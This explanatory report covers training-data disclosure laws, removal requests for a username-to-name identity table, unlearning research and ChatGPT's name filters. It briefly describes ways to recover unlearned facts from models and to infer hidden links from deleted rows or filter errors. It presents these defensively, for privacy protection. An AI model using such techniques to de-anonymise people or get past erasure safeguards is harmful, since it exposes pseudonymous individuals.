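Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out "a common minimal baseline". Blankvoort and colleagues describe a six-page form with sections for general information, data sources and data processing. The data sources section has headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

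The summary is partly meant to help people exercise their data-protection rights, but none of these headings is for personal data. The closest is user data, which covers a provider's own customers, not people mentioned on scraped pages. The processing section covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

Small tables can also go unnamed. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content, and can describe the rest in general terms. For scraped data, larger providers list the top 10% of domains by volume. A table of 5,793 rows would never reach 3% in a large corpus, and a chess club's website would be unlikely to reach the top 10% of domains.

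Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively for published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of these providers had released updated models since the rule took effect. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the rule only from August 2026, so the search shows how companies behaved before they could be penalised.

UniMaia would not need a summary at all, because a model that only predicts chess moves is not a general-purpose one.

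#### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, any cleaning or processing, and whether they contain personal information.

The law covers small projects that the state's privacy act does not. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models that anyone can download, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It also covers people who substantially change another developer's model, for instance by fine-tuning it. Two friends who fine-tune a chess chatbot and offer it free to Californians may therefore have to publish a summary.

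The answer to the question about personal information doesn't reliably show whether a corpus links usernames to legal names. The statute, which Counsel Stack publishes, takes its definition from the privacy act, which excludes "publicly available" information. A developer who believed that an identity table contained only public facts could argue that the honest answer was "no". A "yes" would not help the players much either, because almost any web corpus contains some personal information. The answer would be the same for a corpus with a few stray email addresses as for one with thousands of usernames matched to legal names.

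Early disclosures are vague. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its data "may include personal information" and says it takes steps to reduce the amount. Anthropic describes such information as "incidentally" present in data from the internet, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Neither company names any datasets. Goodwin explains that developers regard their choice of data as a trade secret and that the statute doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be.

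In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Anthropic's document falls short of the statute, though he considers it perhaps the best among its peers. The company writes that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information (statistics about groups of customers) to the extent that their sources contain it. Johnston objects that this is trivially true and that Anthropic should have looked at the data and reported what it found. The same objection applies to every "may include" answer about personal information, since a developer can give one without searching the data for usernames.

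xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, criticising its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, but Popular AI expects California to enforce it through the state's unfair-competition law.

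#### What a player would need

For someone like Ines, a useful disclosure would show whether copperheron is in the corpus. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this membership access, where a person submits a document or phrase and receives a yes or no on whether the corpus contains it. Neither law requires this kind of access.

Letting anyone check whether particular text is in the training data would create its own privacy problem. A suspicious colleague could search for "copperheron" alongside one name after another until a match with Ines's full name confirmed the link. A developer could avoid this by accepting searches for a username only from someone who proves that they control the account, for example by posting a code on its profile. The developer should then reply only through that account.

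### When the record is wrong or missing

Outsiders can rarely check a provenance record. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by querying a model whether the people in its training data consented. They expect that even the push to check claims of consent may have to come from people who know those claims are false. Players listed in an identity table are well placed to notice a false claim, but only if someone tells them the table exists.

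If nobody asked the players for permission, a team that inherits the table should record consent as "none known", however thoroughly it documents the rest. The team can ask the players now, and if a player agrees, future use of her row becomes legitimate. Her agreement doesn't cover copies that people have already downloaded or models already trained on them, and the team can't count players who don't reply as having agreed.

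The team's reputation also can't substitute for the compiler's. Re-hosting a file on a university server or citing it in a paper makes it look more reliable without adding any evidence about who paired the usernames with the names. A second team may then cite the paper as the source, and after a few such steps the words "author unknown" can easily get dropped.

The record can also get separated from the data. A table of usernames and names is a small text file, and anyone who copies its rows into a spreadsheet leaves the dataset card behind. Putting the terms in the file's opening lines helps a little, but those lines often stop programs from reading the table, so users delete them. The hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single letter changes the hash. To recognise an edited copy, a team can plant a few invented pairs in the table, chosen with the same care as those in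 the memorisation test, and search for them later. The team should list these pairs in the private part of the record.

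## Answering removal requests after release

Suppose Ines, who plays chess online as copperheron, discovers that a published identity table pairs her username with her real name. She emails the team that maintains the table, signs with her full name and asks them to delete the row. The row might have been somebody's guess, but her email gives the team written confirmation that it is correct.

Deleting a row after a removal request can suggest to outsiders that the row linked a username to the right name, because anyone who kept the old file can compare it with the new one and see which row is missing. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, 900 of them correct. If 10% of the people in correct rows and 2% of the people in wrong rows ask for removal, the team deletes 90 correct rows and two wrong ones. A deleted row is then about 98% likely to be correct, compared with 90% for a random row in the original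 table.

The team can make deletions less revealing by releasing changes on a fixed schedule and deleting other rows at the same time, such as those with no source. It should also delete a row on request without asking whether the row is correct. If it removed only rows that people had confirmed, every missing row would be a proven match.

### Accepting a request without collecting a name

Ines can request removal without giving her name. She can ask the team to delete every row for copperheron, and prove that she controls the account by briefly posting a random code on its profile. The team then deletes those rows, whatever name is beside the username.

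Dora, whom the table wrongly pairs with copperheron, can't post the code because the account isn't hers. She has to ask by name, but the team has little reason to demand a passport, since a request from an impostor would remove only one row. Proof of identity matters much more when someone asks to see their data, because the answer could reveal to a stranger which username the table gives for Dora. For the same reason, the team should send everyone who requests deletion the same reply, that it has deleted any matching rows, whether or not there were any.

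The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping support asking people for little information when they request removal. An organisation that doesn't need to identify people for its own purpose doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. In that case, most individual rights, including erasure, apply only if the person supplies enough information to be found. The draft also suggests opt-out lists where people can give the details that identify them on a particular website, even before anyone collects their data. A username and the name of the site would be enough.

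OpenAI's procedure suits pseudonymous people less well. *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how Ireland's Data Protection Commission settled one complaint. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train its models. OpenAI explained in November 2024 that its training data isn't indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the requester. It found no instances of the person's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs.

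If Ines made the same request, a search for her email address would miss the club newsletter that gives her name and username. A search for copperheron would find it, and hardly anyone else would choose that username. But she would have to tell OpenAI that the account is hers, so she should send the request from an email address that doesn't contain her name.

### The list of people who asked

A team has to keep a record of the people it removes, or the next download of the source data will add them again. The obvious record is a list of usernames and real names, but that list would contain the same links those people asked the team to remove.

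A safer list contains only keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The team computes the hash for copperheron, stores it and deletes the email. Whenever the team rebuilds the dataset, a program hashes each incoming username and drops any row whose hash is on the list. A thief who steals only the list learns how many people asked for removal, but not who they are. A thief who also has the key can work out the usernames, so the team needs to keep the key on a separate system.

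Dora's request needs a different code. A code for her name alone would also remove everyone else with the same name. A code for the pair "copperheron and Dora" blocks only the false match, but it would miss a new table that spells her name differently. The team can reduce this problem by converting names to one standard form before computing the codes.

Codes work less well for free text, because a program that computes one for each word will miss shortened or misspelled usernames.

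A team that builds its table only from names currently shown on players' own profiles doesn't need to keep a removal list. When a player such as Ines clears her name field, she drops out of the next version without having to write to anyone.

### The dataset and its copies

Deleting a row from UniMaia's identity table would be easy because Siu and Istead store the table separately from the games. If the copperheron row were deleted, the prompts for the next training run would no longer include the name linked to that username, but the model already trained on the old prompts would not change.

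Other people's copies would also stay the same. UniMaia's table is available today only because someone kept a copy after the original host disappeared.

When a dataset's maker withdraws it, others can quickly replace it. On 26 November 2024, a librarian at Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site, uploaded one million public posts from the social network Bluesky, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). The data included each post's author and time. After hundreds of angry replies, he removed it within hours and apologised. Other people then uploaded more Bluesky datasets, one with almost 300 million posts, 404 Media reported. Deleting the first dataset did not prevent the others because anyone could collect the posts from Bluesky's public feed.

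Withdrawn datasets can also stay in use for years. In 2021 Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. Researchers kept using copies and derivatives of two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after their creators withdrew them following criticism over privacy. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* reports that hundreds of papers were based on such datasets.

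Under the GDPR, an organisation that erases someone's data must normally tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data. An email asking 400 people to delete the copperheron row would draw their attention to it. The team should instead ask them to replace the whole file, and leave a notice at the old address that explains the change without listing anyone.

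### The trained model

#### Training again

The most reliable way to remove a link from a model is to delete the data and retrain the model. Siu and Istead needed 31.6 days on two graphics cards to train UniMaia. If 58 people, 1% of those in its table, asked to be removed and the team retrained after each request, the runs would take about five years. The team would have to collect requests and retrain perhaps once or twice a year, and each link would stay in the model until the next retraining.

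Saved checkpoints could shorten retraining. UniMaia trains on the Lichess archive month by month, from 2013 to 2022. If copperheron first played in January 2020, no earlier prompt could have used her row, so the team could restart from the December 2019 checkpoint and retrain on only the last three years of games. ChessGPT, the language model inside UniMaia, would still contain whatever it had learned from its own training data.

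Developers of large general-purpose models are more likely to wait until they train the next model to act on a removal request. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-3.5 in July 2024, about 20 months after it launched ChatGPT, and GPT-4 in April 2025. It didn't use either as the base for its current models.

#### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The simplest method reverses training on the text to be forgotten, adjusting the model's parameters to make "Ines" less likely after "copperheron". Used alone, this soon damages the model's other abilities, so developers combine it with ordinary training on text that the model should keep. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or disrupt the internal signals that the unwanted text produces.

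The ideal test compares a model that has been made to forget data with one that never saw it. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues made this practical by inventing 200 authors and writing 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all of them, then tried to make the models forget between 1% and 10% of the authors. None of the basic methods they tested produced a model that behaved like one that had never learned about those authors.

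Later experiments tested whether facts that a model no longer states are still in its parameters:

- Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then asked about the others, which the retraining had not mentioned. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.
- In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered facts without any retraining. They rounded each parameter to four bits, a routine way to fit a model on a smaller computer. Models treated with methods that try to preserve other abilities had kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after rounding. These methods change each parameter so little that rounding often cancels the change.

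Weijia Shi and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods in 2024 and found that they often reduced a model's general ability and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another. Successive requests would be a problem for an identity table, because the people listed in it would find out about it, and ask for removal, at different times.

Bruce Lee and colleagues developed a more durable method in 2025. They added noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, so that it learned the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. In small experiments, the strongest version resisted recovery of that knowledge as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. It took 60 to 80% as much computation as training from scratch, so a developer who can't afford to retrain probably can't afford this method either.

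None of these experiments involved usernames. The nearest equivalent is the exposure test, which ranks the true name among about a million decoys. Before unlearning anything, a developer should use this test to check whether the model has learned the link, since it may not have done so from a single newsletter. If it has, the developer needs to repeat the test after unlearning, from username to name and from name to username, with reasoning switched on, and again after rounding the parameters and after some further training.

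Unlearning that goes too far can reveal the link in a new way. If running training backwards moves "Ines" from the top of a ranking of a million names to the bottom, she is as easy to spot as before, because a model trained without the link would rarely put her name at either end.

#### Models that people have already downloaded

Everything so far assumes that the developer controls the model. When a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, as Meta does with its Llama models, it can hardly recall or update the copies, as noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) points out. A corrected version replaces the old one only for people who choose to switch. Someone with both versions can ask each one who plays as copperheron and compare the answers to see what the developer tried to remove. Other developers may have built on the old version, as Siu and Istead built on ChessGPT.

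### Filters on the product

A developer that runs its own chatbot can filter the model's responses without changing the model. An output filter scans responses and blocks any that contain an item on a blocklist. Developers usually answer removal requests this way because a filter takes effect immediately and costs almost nothing.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation when it encountered some names. 404 Media reported that if a prompt contained "David Mayer" or the name of either of two American law professors, ChatGPT said it was unable to produce a response and closed the chat. Asking it to read the name backwards didn't help. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

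At least some of the blocks followed complaints about false statements. In 2023 an Australian mayor threatened to sue because ChatGPT had claimed he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI then added a filter on his name, according to TechSpot.

The filter stopped the false claim, but it also stopped every true statement about the mayor and about anyone who shares his name. It also blocked the name David Mayer, so a teacher with that name couldn't have asked ChatGPT to improve his CV, and it was never clear which David Mayer the block was for. OpenAI soon unblocked that name but left five others blocked. Willison (2024) notes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the filter affected the consumer apps but not the interface that other companies use to build products on the same models.

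A narrower filter that blocks only answers containing both "Ines" and "copperheron" could still confirm the link, much as the missing row did. A suspicious colleague could ask whether copperheron is Dora and get an ordinary reply, then ask whether copperheron is Ines and get an error. A developer can avoid this by having the chatbot decline to name the owner of any pseudonymous account unless the owner has made the link public. Because this rule applies to everyone, the developer doesn't need a list that includes Ines.

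Web search may correct false claims, but it can also reveal true links that are missing from a model's training data. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained that ChatGPT had described him as the convicted murderer of two of his children. ChatGPT no longer does so, which noyb attributes to its access to the web, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Search helped him because no web page supported the false story. Ines's link is true, and a chatbot with search could find it in the club newsletter, so she may achieve more by asking the club to edit the page than by writing to an AI company.

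### How regulators have applied the right to erasure

The GDPR lets people demand that an organisation erase their data in several situations, including when it no longer needs the data, when it used the data unlawfully, and when they object and it has no overriding reason to continue. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and there are exceptions for freedom of expression and some research. How much of this a developer must apply to a trained model is still unsettled.

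noyb has brought two complaints that bear on the question. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts, which leaves the false information in the system. The Austrian regulator passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and it was still pending more than a year and a half after noyb filed it (noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*). The second is the Norwegian man's complaint. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false story and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing such results. That case also went to Ireland, and noyb's annual report, published in August 2026, still lists it as pending.

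The Irish regulator closed the 2023 request for training data without ruling on it. It asked the complainant to say if they were dissatisfied with OpenAI's answer, heard nothing and treated the complaint as withdrawn. OpenAI's promise to filter future training runs was therefore enough to end the case, but the settlement doesn't establish that such a promise meets the law.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over its legal basis for training, what it told users, an unreported data breach and missing age checks. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It had been the only final decision by a European regulator about ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court had not yet published its reasons, and the regulator could still appeal.

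In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators reported on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to see, correct or delete their information. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI explained that making a model forget specific personal information is not currently feasible. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters, and the model holds no separate copy of a fact to delete. OpenAI instead adds a person's verified details to a blocklist and filters them out of future training.

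The regulators accepted blocking as a pragmatic way to handle corrections, but objected that it doesn't help people when OpenAI can't verify their connection to the information. When a requester has a common name and no other identifier, OpenAI says only whether the name appears in its training data. This problem is worst for pseudonymous people, who have usually taken care that nothing connects them to what they wrote.

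OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made changes. It now masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in web data before training, and it can block a single detail about a public figure instead of everything about them. It also keeps retired datasets as a historical benchmark, and has promised to respect people's legal rights over the personal information in them. It has not committed to removing anything from a trained model.

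The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their laws require consent that OpenAI never obtained for scraped data.

Ines may have a stronger claim over one of her forum posts than over her chess games. In the post, she asked about a medicine she takes, and the GDPR gives health information special protection. Under the EDPB's draft, a developer that scraped such a post by accident should delete it from its datasets once her request makes it plausible that the post concerns her health. If the information appears in the model's answers, the developer should block it immediately. The draft treats unlearning as a longer-term measure that could replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee that specific data is gone.
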